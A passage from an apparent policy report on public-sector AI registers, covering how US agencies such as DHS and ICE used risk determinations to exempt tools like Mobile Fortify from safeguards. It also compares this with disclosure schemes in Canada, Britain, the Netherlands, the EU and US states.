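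Brookings found gaps in the risk information for more than 85% of deployed high-impact uses. In the AI Analytics register, impact assessments and appeal processes were the safeguards furthest behind. Agencies answered the question about impact assessments for 128 of the 445 high-impact uses. They had finished the assessment for 37 of them and were still working on the other 91. They also answered the question about appeals for 128 uses, and had an appeal process in place for only 16.

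For each safeguard, agencies reported nothing for about 71% of high-impact uses, but that share overstates the failure because it includes pilots and unfinished systems. OMB's file also probably leaves out the update from the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA). The VA told FedScoop that it had complied with OMB's requirements, which would mean it had finished testing all 90 of its deployed high-impact uses, but in the file agencies report finished testing for only 45 uses across the whole government.

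FedScoop's check of 28 agencies gives a better picture of the weeks around the deadline. The table combines its findings with the AI Analytics counts.

| Position in April 2026 | Agencies | High-impact uses |
|---|---|---|
| Filled in all nine fields | Veterans Affairs | 215, about 90 of them deployed |
| Reported full compliance | Labor | 1 |
| Left gaps | NASA, State, Environmental Protection Agency | 6 |
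| Removed the label from its deployed uses | Energy | 29 before the change |
| Posted no update and did not reply | Justice, Homeland Security, Health and Human Services, Transportation, Commerce | At least 171 |

The agencies in the last row had at least 38% of the government's high-impact uses, or about three quarters if the VA's uses are excluded from the total. Some of these agencies' uses were not in operation, so they did not have to provide answers about them, but the government-wide picture still depends heavily on the VA.

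The VA's update left no field blank, but FedScoop doesn't report how many of the answers were "yes," so it isn't clear how many safeguards were finished.

The State Department had gaps in appeals, and NASA had gaps in monitoring and independent review. Later that month, a NASA spokeswoman told FedScoop that all of the agency's use cases had completed an impact assessment. OMB makes independent review part of that assessment, so NASA either finished the review in the meantime or used "impact assessment" to mean something less demanding.

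The Justice Department has more high-impact uses than any agency except the VA. According to FEDagent, several of its components had not completed the required assessments when the department published its 2025 inventory, and they described the work as in progress. Patrick Eddington of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, complained that readers can't tell how good the tools are or who is auditing them.

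A partial government shutdown had limited Homeland Security's work for more than 50 days, which partly excused its silence. Darrell West of Brookings didn't accept this excuse, since agencies had known the deadline was coming.

### How many flagged uses left by determination

Agencies don't have to fill in the nine fields for a use they presumed to be high-impact and then ruled out. OMB's file gives a rough measure of how often this happens.

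The file has 3,611 uses. Agencies labeled 445 of them high-impact and determined that another 110 were not, despite the presumption that they were. Together, these 555 uses make up about 15% of the inventory. The 110 account for 19.8% of that group, or about one in five.

One in five is a minimum for the presumed categories, because some of the 445 may be labeled high-impact under the general definition instead. If 100 of them were, the rate would be 110 out of 455, or 24%. AI Analytics warns that a text search of the file for "high-impact" also picks up the 110, which inflates the count of high-impact uses by about a quarter.

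The estimate covers only uses that agencies published and flagged. It leaves out systems outside the scope of the rules, entries that agencies omitted or withheld, and tools that an agency wrongly classed as ordinary without writing a determination. The other 3,056 entries are in the lowest risk class or have no label. If 1% of them belonged in a presumed category, agencies would have missed about 31 more uses. At 3.6%, they would have missed 110, the same as the number of determinations.

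The rate also does not show how many determinations were wrong, or how many people each one affects. A tool that checks travelers at the border counts the same as one that a single office uses twice a month. The 445 also include pilots and unfinished systems, so agencies were not applying the safeguards to all of them.

### Homeland Security's inventory in January 2026

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) is a good agency to audit because it accounts for many of these determinations. It published its 2025 inventory on January 28, 2026. FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026) counted 205 active uses, of which DHS classed 51 as high-impact and 108 as not high-impact. DHS presumed the other 46 to be high-impact but determined that they were not.

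DHS therefore set aside the presumption for nearly half of the active uses it flagged or presumed. If OMB's file contains the same 46 determinations, the rest of the government did so for about one in seven. DHS submitted less than 7% of the entries in the federal inventory but made about 42% of the determinations.

The department's work explains some of this. Customs and Border Protection (CBP), which polices the borders, and Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which finds and deports people inside the country, reported more than half of the department's uses. Nextgov/FCW's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026) counted 86 law enforcement uses across the department, 35 of them high-impact. Many policing and border tools fall into OMB's presumed categories, so DHS had to consider the presumption for more uses than most agencies did.

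But DHS also judged its tools more leniently than the VA did. For most of the 46, DHS argued that the technology only supported a decision and was not the decision's principal basis. In an article carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer, a VA spokesman similarly called the VA's AI a "support tool" that leaves final decisions to staff. The VA nevertheless kept the high-impact label on far more uses than any other agency.

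One of the 46 is ELITE, a Palantir tool that extracts addresses from records such as warrants and rap sheets for ICE's deportation officers. DHS determined that ELITE isn't high-impact, reasoning that it produces only addresses and that officers review them before acting. This fairly describes how officers decide whom to arrest, but the address also determines which home they visit, so an error could send them to the wrong household.

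DHS also narrowed its risk labels under the previous administration. New America's *DHS Must Continue Publishing Its AI Inventory* reports that the department first classed 33% of its 2024 uses as affecting rights or safety, then cut the share to about 20%. The two years aren't strictly comparable, but the narrowing began before the 2025 rules.

The published list may also be incomplete. DHS says its inventory covers "unclassified and non-sensitive" uses, according to the *Glossary* of a website that republishes the data. "Non-sensitive" comes from the 2020 executive order and is looser than OMB's current standard, which requires a legal or policy reason for withholding. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026) mentions an earlier audit in which the department's inspector general found 66 uses that DHS had left out of its public reporting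 without formal justification.

### What DHS changed by July 2026

DHS published an updated inventory in July, more than three months after the deadline for the safeguards. EconoTimes dates the update June 12, which may be when the department prepared the file. OMB told agencies to update their inventories to reflect the deadline but didn't say by when, so the late posting is less serious than it sounds. The more serious problem, which Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology pointed out, is that from April to July the public had no information about safeguards for some tools that DHS could use only if the safeguards were in place.

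FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) compared the two versions. DHS had generally filled in the risk fields for its more than 50 high-impact uses. These are the main changes to individual entries.

| Tool | January 2026 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Traveler Self-Service Mobile Identity (CBP) | High-impact, risk fields filled in | Determined not high-impact, risk fields erased |
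| Consular Consolidated Database (Citizenship and Immigration Services) | High-impact | Determined not high-impact, with a reason |
| License Plate Capture and Analysis (ICE) | High-impact, safeguards "in-progress" | Pilot, risk fields erased |
| Real-Time Language Translation Services (ICE) | Pre-deployment, no start date | Deployed since June 2025 |
| Hurricane Score (ICE) | High-impact | Retired |
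| AI-assisted résumé screening (ICE) | High-impact | Retired |
| FLIR 280 HD (Coast Guard) | High-impact pilot | Retired |
| AskTSA (Transportation Security Administration) | Deployed | Deleted |
| Answer Engine (Transportation Security Administration) | Lower risk class | High-impact |

Five of these changes freed a high-impact tool from the minimum practices: two determinations, two retirements and a return to pilot status. Each may be correct, depending on the reasons for it.

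CBP gave no reason for downgrading the traveler identity tool. Tom Bowman, a lawyer at the Center for Democracy & Technology, called this perhaps the most troubling entry, because CBP had done the work and then deleted the evidence. OMB doesn't require risk answers for a use that isn't high-impact, but it doesn't tell agencies to delete them. It requires a public summary and justification for each determination. Unless DHS has posted the justification somewhere else, it has not met that requirement. Someone who saw only the July version would not know that CBP had ever filled in the risk fields.

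Immigration officers use the visa database, which includes face recognition, to look for fraud when they screen visa applications. DHS explained that it works as an advanced search function and that its output isn't a principal basis for any decision. This entry is much better than CBP's because an auditor can test the explanation. "Search function" describes file retrieval well, but it fits face recognition less well, since an officer may treat a failed match as evidence of fraud. The auditor should ask what officers do when a face doesn't match.

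**The license plate tool.** By July, ICE had been using this tool for about ten months, since September 2025. DHS didn't explain why it now called the tool a pilot. The new label could be right if ICE had cut back its use, but the inventory doesn't show how widely the tool is used. ICE's earlier answers had all been "in-progress," so it erased no record of finished work, but it did erase its admission that the safeguards were incomplete, just when that answer would have meant switching the tool off.

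In January, DHS listed ICE's translation tool as still in development, although ICE had been using it for about seven months. Because of that incorrect listing, ICE didn't have to fill in the risk fields. ICE uses the tool in immigration interviews, where a mistranslated answer could hurt someone's case. According to Just Security, DHS had earlier concluded that the tool did not affect rights, partly because staff would not rely on it alone for vital material. Bowman praised the July entry for naming the vendor, the risks and the steps to reduce them, but pointed out that the disclosure came a year late. The two inventories don't show whether ICE hid the tool or chose the wrong stage on the form.

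ICE introduced the **Hurricane Score** in February 2019 to estimate, on a scale of one to five, how likely people with pending immigration cases who were not in detention were to disappear. DHS gave no reason for retiring it. Valerie Wirtschafter of Brookings guessed that it hadn't helped in the way ICE intended. If ICE has stopped using the score, the rule worked, whatever the reason for retiring it. The 2026 inventory should still list the score as retired, and an auditor should look there for any new tool that ranks the same people.

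ICE's résumé screening tool lasted about six months. Starting in January 2026, it used OpenAI's GPT-4 to score job candidates while ICE was still testing it and working on its impact assessment. NBC News had reported that an error in an AI résumé screener sent ICE recruits to offices without training, though it isn't clear whether this was the same tool.

The January inventory listed the Coast Guard's tool for spotting people in distress in the water as a pilot, but FedScoop reported that it had been operational since September 2024.

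The deleted AskTSA entry described an assistant that sorted travelers' questions and summarized their concerns for human agents. The stakes are low, but an agency that stops using a tool should list it as retired for a year. If the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) still uses the assistant, the entry should have stayed.

TSA's Answer Engine, which the agency uses in screening, went live on June 11. DHS upgraded it to high-impact and described its safeguards, but marked the appeal process as not applicable. Bowman saw the upgrade as proof that reclassification can work, and objected to the missing appeal process because an error could stop someone from traveling or lead to detention. Launching after April 3 isn't a violation in itself, because an agency may introduce a high-impact tool at any time if it has completed the practices first.

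DHS has since made its internal AI rules easier to waive. Wilkinson (2026), in *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy*, reported that a revised directive took effect in September. The directive keeps the department's ban on improper large-scale surveillance but lets the chief AI officer waive any of its requirements, including the ban. Bowman objected that the privacy and civil rights offices don't review these waivers and that the waivers have no expiration date.

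The waivers must be consistent with law and government-wide policy, so the chief AI officer can't use them to avoid OMB's own procedure for the minimum practices. But OMB only requires agencies to publish waivers of those practices, so DHS could waive its surveillance ban without listing the waiver in its inventory. In September ICE also signed a $125 million contract with Thomson Reuters Special Services for services that could monitor a million people. ICE told Wilkinson that it would assess any AI in that work under the directive, so an auditor should look for an entry in the 2026 inventory.

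### Mobile Fortify

Mobile Fortify is a phone app that ICE and CBP officers use to identify people. An officer photographs a face or an identity document, or captures fingerprints with the phone's camera. The app sends the data to CBP, whose systems compare it with government records and return possible matches with biographical details. ICE wrote in its inventory entry, reproduced in *Mobile Fortify*, that the app lets officers identify people faster than they could by searching several separate systems.

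The public learned about the app from the press. In February 2025 DHS completed a privacy threshold analysis, a short form that determines whether a full privacy impact assessment is necessary. ICE began using the app on May 20. On June 26 the news site 404 Media reported the app's existence from leaked emails, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE launches new facial recognition app to identify people*. One email told deportation officers to use the app on people whose identity they did not know. CBP had previously used facial recognition mainly at ports of entry.

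In a November 2025 coalition letter, EPIC (2025) objected that ICE had no privacy impact assessment specific to the app. The threshold analysis had found that one was necessary, but privacy officers at CBP and ICE decided that existing documents were enough. One of those documents covers an ICE enforcement database. An assessment of a database can explain how ICE stores and shares records, but it may not cover the risk of misidentifying someone on the street.

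DHS first listed the Mobile Fortify app in its inventory in January 2026, eight months after ICE began using it. The entry included information the government had not confirmed before, such as the name of CBP's supplier, the Japanese company NEC, as Biometric Update's *ICE facial recognition app Mobile Fortify powered by NEC* pointed out. ICE classed the app as high-impact but had finished none of the nine items. It wrote that it would identify potential impacts during the impact assessment. Its answer on operator training was about monitoring protocols, apparently because someone had copied the wrong line.

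ICE still had nine weeks to meet the deadline, but officers were already using the app on the public while ICE was working out what harm it could do. *Black Migrants Bear Brunt of ICE's Facial Recognition Push* (Gurmu, Opoti and Mohamed, 2026), an opinion article, describes agents using it during a large immigration operation in Minnesota in early 2026. The City of Minneapolis attributes about 4,000 arrests to the operation. Nobody has published how many of them involved the app, or how many scans returned the wrong person.

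According to MeriTalk, members of Congress had asked ICE whether anyone tested the app before its launch. ICE stated in its entry that it "did not train, test, or evaluate" the models, which belong to CBP, and referred readers to CBP's entry. But when an agency has no access to a model, OMB requires it to test by other means, such as submitting examples and checking the results. A test under CBP's conditions may also be a poor guide to how the app performs for ICE, because a traveler at an airport stands still in good light, while an officer on the street may be photographing someone who is turning away.

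ICE also answered "None" to the question about whether the model uses demographic variables, such as race or sex, as inputs. A face recognition system can use none of them and still make more mistakes with some groups than others, so the answer doesn't show that the app is equally accurate for everyone.

In the updated inventory, ICE changed its answer on monitoring to "Yes, sufficient monitoring protocols have been established," as quoted by EconoTimes. ICE gave no results from the monitoring. The answer doesn't show when ICE set up the protocols, so an outsider can't tell whether they existed on April 3. If any of the required practices was still missing on that date, ICE should have stopped using the app or obtained a waiver.

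Cox (2026), in *ICE's Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces*, reported in June that ICE planned to give a face recognition app that checks immigration status to potentially more than a thousand agencies. The federal inventory doesn't cover what a local police force does for its own purposes. An auditor should check whether ICE lists sharing the app as a separate use or treats it as part of an existing entry.

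### Is a completed field a good assessment?

GAO reviewed the DHS inventory in February 2026 and found that it contained the required information, according to EconoTimes. An entry like the one for Mobile Fortify could meet that standard, since "in-progress" is an answer. In October, Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026) accused DHS and ICE of failing to meet even the Trump administration's minimal transparency standards and argued that the public can't use the inventory to judge the risks of particular systems (*DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law*). GAO and these critics could both be right, because GAO checked whether the information was there and the critics asked whether it was useful.

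To judge the quality of the work, a reader needs an impact assessment. No agency appears to have published a full one written under M-25-21. The Labor Department's compliance plan describes the form it uses, which the department called meticulous, according to FedScoop. But readers can't tell from the form alone how carefully officials fill it in.

Even an honest assessment could miss important risks, because OMB gives agencies limited guidance on what to look for. In March 2026, GAO compared OMB's AI guidance with ten privacy challenges identified by an expert panel. The guidance fully addressed two of them and did not specify the known privacy risks that agencies should consider. EconoTimes reports that OMB has also dropped an explicit 2024 requirement to check whether a system performs worse for some demographic groups, although agencies must still describe any data about legally protected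 classes and plan for negative effects.

M-25-21 still requires enough to make the Mobile Fortify assessment worth reading. ICE has to compare the app with how officers previously identified people, using specific measures or a reasoned analysis. A serious comparison would include the share of scans that return the wrong person in field conditions, and what happens to that person before anyone notices the error. ICE also has to explain why the data suit this purpose, which should mean addressing the difference between border photographs and street photographs.

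An auditor can request the assessment under FOIA. ICE may black out the match threshold and other technical details, but removing the date an official accepted the risk should be harder to justify. If that date is later than April 3, 2026, ICE should be able to produce a waiver or show that officers had stopped using the app.

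## How exemptions work in registers outside the US federal government

Auditors usually have to request US impact assessments under FOIA, whereas Canadian federal departments have to publish theirs. Other governments also differ from the US in who sets the risk class and how much the public can see of police and security systems. Canada is worth the closest look because it has both published assessments and a national register, and their exemptions differ.

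### Canada's directive and its exclusions

Canada's main rule is the Directive on Automated Decision-Making. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, the department that oversees federal administration, introduced it in 2019. The directive applies to systems that make or support administrative decisions, which are decisions that can affect a person's or business's legal rights, privileges or interests.

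According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the directive covers any system that gives an officer a score, a summary or a recommendation at any point in the process, even if the officer makes the final decision. Canadian officials therefore don't need anything like the US principal-basis test. The guide lists résumé-screening tools that choose candidates for interview as covered. The Government of Canada's *Amendments to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* brought hiring within scope in 2023 by extending the rules to internal services.

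The directive also covers software that follows human-written rules, if the software replaces or assists someone's judgment. It does not cover a program that rejects applicants under 18 because a regulation sets that age, but it does cover a fraud score built from investigators' own ideas about what looks suspicious, even if a computer learned none of the weights. The US AI inventory would not include a score made entirely of such rules.

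The Canadian directive also covers pilots whose outputs contribute to decisions about real clients. Only research and testing that affect nobody are exempt. The benefit-fraud pilot described earlier would have to follow the directive from the first claim it scored.

Exclusions from Canada's Directive on Automated Decision Making depend mostly on who runs the system and how old it is. The directive covers about 97 federal institutions. The Canada Revenue Agency is outside it because of its founding law, and the Canadian Armed Forces are outside it because they don't meet the legal definition of a department, though the civilian Department of National Defence is covered. If the tax agency used a model to choose returns for audit, as the IRS does, the directive would not require an assessment. In the fall of 2024, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Overview 4th review of the Directive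 on Automated Decision Making* proposed ending another exclusion, for the independent officers who report to Parliament.

Systems that departments bought or developed before April 1, 2020 are exempt until someone significantly modifies them. Routine maintenance and most retraining don't count as significant modifications. A department that gives an old system to another department, or starts using it on a different group of clients, has to treat it as new. The exemption has no end date, so a department can keep an old system outside the rules for as long as it avoids major upgrades.

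National security systems are also exempt, but the Government of Canada asks departments to follow every requirement they can meet without harming security. It says a department can sometimes publish the assessment even for these systems, because the questionnaire avoids sensitive information. This advice is more specific than OMB's encouragement to US intelligence agencies. It is also more useful to an auditor, because a department that published nothing should be able to explain which requirement would have harmed security.

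A department that can't meet a requirement can ask a government-wide architecture review board for an exception, once two of the department's senior officials have approved the request. This process separates the person who wants the tool from the person who excuses it better than the US waiver does. But the guide includes no instruction for the board or the department to publish the exception, whereas US agencies must publish their waivers.

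### A risk class set by a formula

Canadian officials fill in a questionnaire, and a formula turns their answers into one of four impact levels, so they don't choose a system's risk class directly. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* sets out the scoring.

| Part of the questionnaire | Questions | Most points |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 |
| System | 9 | 17 |
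| Algorithm | 9 | 15 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 |
| Data | 16 | 55 |
| Total risk score | 65 | 169 |
| Consultations and other mitigation | 41 | 77 |

A system's level depends on the percentage of risk points it scores. Up to 25% is Level I (little or no impact), up to 50% is Level II (moderate), up to 75% is Level III (high), and above 75% is Level IV (very high). A department that earns at least 80% of the mitigation points (at least 62 of 77) deducts 15% from its risk score.

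If the benefit-fraud tool scores 95 of 169 risk points, or 56%, it is at Level III. If the department also earns 62 mitigation points, the risk score falls to 80.75, or 48%, and the tool drops to Level II. The deduction can lower the level of any system that starts between 51% and about 58%, or between 76% and about 88%. Some reward for good safeguards is reasonable, but Level III has stricter requirements than Level II, so a department that promises enough safeguards on the form can avoid some of the mandatory ones.

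The scoring also gives data more points than impact. A system with the highest possible score for both the decision and its impact, and no points elsewhere, would have 60 of 169 points (36%) and be classed as moderate. This is an extreme case, because a system that affects people so severely would almost certainly score points for its data or algorithm. But a tool that does serious harm using simple data could still be classed a level lower than a reader would expect.

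The rule for unknown answers is harder to defend. Under the instructions, officials who don't know the answer to a question choose the option with the lowest score. A department that never asked its vendor how a model works can therefore get a lower risk class than one that asked and received a worrying answer. Using the highest score instead would give officials a reason to find out.

The formula makes the classification easier to check. An outsider who doubts a published Canadian assessment can change the answer that looks wrong and recalculate the level, while one who disagrees with a US determination has to argue about what "principal basis" means. The Secretariat can also ask a department for evidence to support its answers.

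Employment and Social Development Canada, which pays unemployment benefits, uses a machine learning model to find claims where a recalculation would change nothing, so that officers can work on the others. The department scored the model at Level I in the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*. The Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* requires expert review only from Level II upward, so the model didn't need one. At Level I, the department also didn't have to notify claimants.

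The department has a good argument for the low level, because the model is meant to set aside work that makes no difference to anyone. But its mistakes would affect claimants whose payments should have changed. A peer reviewer would want to test how often that happens, but under the formula the department has no duty to commission a peer review. Even at higher levels, the department commissions the review itself, although it must publish the review or a plain-language summary before the system is used.

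### How many assessments Canada has published

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires a department to release the final results of an assessment before putting the system into production. In April 2024, four years after the rules began to apply to new systems, the public collection had 18 entries, according to CTV News' *Federal government used AI in hundreds of initiatives, new research database shows*. By then, Joanna Redden, who researches government use of data, had assembled a database of 303 automated tools, as she described in The Conversation.

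Some of the 285 apparently missing assessments were not required. The Treasury Board told CTV News that the directive requires an assessment only where AI can have significant effects, such as in administrative decisions. Redden's database counted uses of every kind, including some that the directive excludes. But no official list showed which of the 303 uses were exempt and why, so nobody outside government could work out how many assessments were actually missing.

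The number of published assessments has grown slowly. The World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* found 22 in August 2024, nearly half of them for the immigration department. That department has also assessed some of the most sensitive tools. In August 2025, it used the Government of Canada's open data portal to publish an assessment of the face recognition that checks identities and detects fraud in passport applications. Because it includes this system, the collection gives readers more information than US agencies do, even though it is small.

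### Canada's AI register

Canada also began publishing a register of AI systems on November 28, 2025. *Canada launches first register of AI uses in federal government* (2025) describes more than 400 systems from 42 institutions, from early research to tools in full operation. The register is much wider than the directive in some respects. It includes systems that are not involved in decisions about individuals, and it covers the tax agency, which lists a model that searches billions of records and access logs for fraudulent transactions.

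The Secretariat built this early version from existing records, including impact assessments, answers to access to information requests and parliamentary questions, descriptions of personal data holdings, and an inventory of services, according to the Government of Canada's description of the dataset. An outside auditor would search similar sources to find omissions from a US inventory. This method finds systems that officials forgot to report, but it misses any system that doesn't appear in those records.

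*Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analyzes all 409 entries in Canada's federal AI register. Only about a fifth of Canada's more than 200 federal departments and agencies appear in it. The others may have no AI, or the compilers may not have found it. About 86% of the listed systems are for internal use. About 44% were in development and 39% in production.

About 21% of the entries (roughly 88 systems) involve personal information, and another 24% don't specify their data practices. The border agency's name-matching tool, used to flag high-risk travelers and goods, draws on 28 collections of personal data, more than any other system. The agency also lists a tool that scores the risk of low-value courier packages. An auditor could look for a published assessment of each system that uses personal information, supports decisions about people, and is no longer in development.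 Where an assessment is missing, the department could then say which exclusion applies.

Das and colleagues also examine what the descriptions leave out. Entries rarely explain how staff learn to interpret a tool's output or how officers correct its mistakes. Many describe gains in speed but don't mention error, even for tasks such as classification where some error is certain. One entry for a system that checks identity documents by computer vision mentions only that it works when "certain criteria are met." The researchers conclude that the register presents AI as a reliable tool and gives people little to contest. Their reading is interpretive, and they didn't test any of the tools or look for missing systems. Their study is therefore evidence about the quality of entries and not about which systems the register omits.

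The exemptions from Canada's federal AI register are still unsettled. BABL AI's *Canada Launches First-Ever Public Register Tracking AI Use Across Federal Government* reports that the register leaves out low-risk AI built into common commercial products, such as spell checkers. In *Canada's proposed AI Register*, law professor Scassa expects the government to consider exclusions for cybersecurity, national security and policing. She accepts the case for the first two, but argues that the public should be told about face recognition and predictive policing, while some fraud detection tools may need more discretion. She also raises the difficulty of deciding which chatbot uses to report. She thinks an employee who uses one to summarize a single article needn't report it, but a tribunal that routinely has AI summarize the evidence should.

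The current version also lacks information the government promised. The Government of Canada's *National Action Plan on Open Government Commitment* calls for information on how each model was trained, how its owner checks for bias and what counts as success. The 409 entries have no fields for these, and no links to the published impact assessments. The government consulted the public between January and March 2026 and said it would report the results in the fall. Departments are due to begin regular updates once an improved version is available, so the 409 entries are best treated as a starting list.

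### Britain

Under Britain's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, public bodies fill in a form for each tool that significantly influences a decision with public effect or interacts directly with the public. There is no risk score, so the main classification is whether a tool is in scope, and the body that uses the tool decides that. Bodies can withhold information on grounds modeled on the country's Freedom of Information Act.

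The government announced in February 2024 that the standard would be mandatory for central departments. In November 2024, The Guardian reported that no department had registered a tool since then. A batch of records followed in December, and the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee counted 33 in January 2025 (*Use of AI in Government*, 2025). In an earlier National Audit Office survey, 32 of 87 public bodies said they had already deployed AI.

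The two figures don't measure the same thing, since many of those tools would have been internal ones that the standard doesn't cover. But exemptions probably don't explain the delay, because departments began publishing within weeks of the press report. It seems more likely that nobody had enforced the duty to publish. The standard is a government policy with no penalty for a department that publishes nothing, much like the OMB memos in the US.

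### The Netherlands

The Dutch government opened its algorithm register in December 2022. National and local bodies publish their own entries in a searchable database, and the entries can cover software that isn't AI. Much of the Dutch interest in the subject comes from the childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud, partly with the help of a risk-scoring model.

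The Dutch register is unusually open about policing. Scassa counted 13 entries related to police work, including face recognition and predictive policing models. Some entries also list the specific data that an algorithm uses. This openness weakens the argument that police can't disclose such tools without helping criminals, at least for the kinds of tool the Dutch police have listed.

The Netherlands also has the best outside check of any scheme here. For *Focus on AI in central government* (2024), the Netherlands Court of Audit asked 70 government organizations what AI they used or were trying out. They reported 433 systems, of which only 5%, or about 22, were in the public register. The organizations had not assessed the risks of more than half of the systems.

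Part of that gap was legitimate, because the law didn't yet require bodies to publish, the government had asked them to start with the algorithms that mattered most, and some of the 433 were experiments. The auditors relied on what organizations told them, so the real total may have been higher. The 5% figure shows how little a register may contain when publication is voluntary, even in a country with strong political reasons to fill it.

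### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, regulates companies as well as governments. It doesn't apply to AI used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes, no matter who runs it. A police force that uses the same product for national security work and ordinary policing would have to comply with the Act when using it for ordinary policing.

The act lists high-risk uses in areas such as public benefits, hiring, policing and migration. A provider, which is the organization that develops the system or has it developed, can decide that a system on the list isn't high-risk if it doesn't materially influence decisions. It must meet at least one of four conditions:

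- it performs a narrow procedural task;
- it improves the result of work that a person has already finished;
- it detects patterns in earlier decisions, or departures from them, without replacing human review;
- it does preparatory work for an assessment.

A listed system that profiles individuals is always high-risk, even if the provider disagrees. The benefit-fraud tool would probably be on the list if a public authority used it to help decide whether to cut or reclaim benefits, and scoring claimants from their personal data is profiling. The provider then couldn't avoid the high-risk classification by arguing, as US agencies often do, that the tool only supports an investigator.

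The EU rule lets the provider, which may be selling the product, decide whether a system is exempt. The provider must document its reasoning before the system goes on the market and show it to regulators on request. The 2024 text also requires the provider to register systems it has declared exempt in an EU database, so regulators can see how many exemptions a company has claimed. Regulators can fine a provider that misclassified a system to avoid the rules. No US rule requires vendors to make a similar declaration.

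In November 2025, the European Commission proposed removing this registration duty to reduce paperwork. It also proposed delaying the high-risk rules, which were due to apply from August 2, 2026. The European Parliament and the member states reached an agreement in May 2026 that appears to keep the duty and postpone the rules for the listed uses to December 2, 2027. Anyone planning an audit should confirm both points in the published amending law.

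Under the EU AI Act, high-risk systems for law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control go into a secure section of the database that only the Commission and national authorities can see. The Act's 2024 text also exempts older systems until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. Canada's exemption for older systems has no such deadline.

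The non-public section is a compromise between the Dutch practice of publishing police entries and the US practice of letting agencies remove them. A regulator can at least count the entries hidden from the public, but the people most likely to be misidentified by a police or border system can't look it up.

### California and Connecticut

California passed a law in 2023 that requires its technology department to list the high-risk automated decision systems that state agencies use. The definition covers systems that assist or replace human judgment in decisions with a legal or similarly significant effect, such as decisions on housing, jobs, health care or criminal justice. The wording is broad and closer to Canada's than to the US federal test. In 2025 the department reported that state agencies had no such systems.

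CalMatters, a nonprofit news outlet covering the state government, pointed to systems that seem to fit the definition. California's prisons use scores that estimate how likely a person is to commit another crime. The state's unemployment agency had used a vendor's fraud scores to stop payment on about 1.1 million claims at the end of 2020, and the legislature's analysts later found that around 600,000 of them were legitimate. If the agency had stopped using those scores by the time of the survey, leaving them out was correct. The omission of the prison scores is harder to explain, unless officials decided that a score doesn't "assist" the people who read it.

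The technology department relied on what agencies reported and didn't check their contracts or how they used the tools. The definition covers any system that assists a decision, so the list should have been long. It was empty because each agency applied the definition to its own systems and no one was responsible for questioning reports of zero.

Under a 2023 law, Connecticut publishes a yearly list of every AI system its agencies use. The list records whether each system made, informed or materially supported a decision, and whether anyone assessed its impact. An agency can list a system without classifying it as high-risk, and readers can identify the consequential ones themselves. Ontario also requires its ministries to report their AI uses every year, but Scassa notes that the reports are internal and that the public learns only of systems that deal with people directly or help decide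 their cases.

### Comparing the designs with their results

| Scheme | Who sets the risk class | Police and security systems | Latest dated count | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada, assessments | A formula, from the department's answers | National security exempt; some published voluntarily | 22 (August 2024) | Redden's database of 303 tools, many out of scope |
| Canada, register | No risk class | Some border tools listed; exclusions undecided | 409 (November 2025) | Das and colleagues, on content only |
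| Britain | No score; the body decides if a tool is in scope | Withheld on freedom of information grounds | 33 (January 2025) | Parliamentary criticism of slow publication |
| Netherlands | The body that publishes | 13 police entries | About 22 of 433 AI systems (2024) | National auditors' survey |
| EU | The provider, within legal limits | National security exempt; police and migration not public | Duties not yet in force | None yet |
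| California | Each agency | No systems of any kind reported | 0 (2025) | CalMatters' examples |

These schemes can't be ranked by their number of entries, because Canada's register includes unfinished projects, Britain's standard leaves out internal tools, and the Dutch register accepts software that isn't AI.

The Canadian formula is the most distinctive design, but there is no evidence yet that it classifies systems more accurately than an official would. To test this, reviewers would have to score a sample of systems without seeing the department's answers, then compare the levels. Because there are so few assessments, and nearly half come from the immigration department, even a careful comparison would reflect how that department's officials fill in the form more than how well the form works.

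Default publication has a clearer effect, since the public can read Canadian assessments but not US ones, even though the US government lists many times more systems. Having to publish may also discourage departments from starting an assessment, or encourage them to describe a system as outside the directive. Readers can't rule this out from the published assessments, which don't cover the systems that departments decided were exempt.

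Outside auditors have produced the most useful numbers. The Dutch survey and GAO's review of the IRS are the only checks that compared a public list with a fuller one, and both found that most systems were missing from the public list. The auditors could find these gaps because they had access to the fuller lists. Similar gaps could exist in Britain or Canada, but no one has measured them.

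## Writing exemptions that keep high-stakes systems in

The legal duty to keep federal AI inventories lapses around the start of 2028, so Congress will soon have to decide whether to renew it and in what form. States face the same drafting problem, and Anex-Ries (2025), in *Best Practices for Public Sector AI Use Case Inventories*, counted at least 13 that require some kind of inventory. These laws need some exemptions, but drafters can choose what an agency must do to use one and who finds out about it.

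### What to list and what to seal

Some mandates, including those of Alabama, California, Delaware and Maryland, cover only high-risk or generative AI. This keeps the list short, but if an agency underestimates a system's risk, the system is left off, as may have happened with California's prison scores. When agencies list everything, readers can see a wrong risk label and question it. OMB already tells federal agencies to "err on the side of inclusion" when they are unsure.

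A full list also helps the agency. GAO found two Internal Revenue Service (IRS) units with separate AI tools for spotting audit issues on the same tax form. Officials behind one of the tools said they might have saved time and money if they had known about the other.

Narrower exemptions can clutter an inventory with more entries. In a spreadsheet that GAO released with its IRS review, 32 entries in a row are taxpayer chatbots, according to the National Taxpayers Union's *Keeping Humans in the Loop*. Anex-Ries recommends short summaries and searchable labels, which would help readers without removing any entries. Agencies now drop retired uses from the list after a year. OMB could restore a rule from its 2024 guidance, under which agencies kept those uses on the list permanently and marked them as no longer in use.

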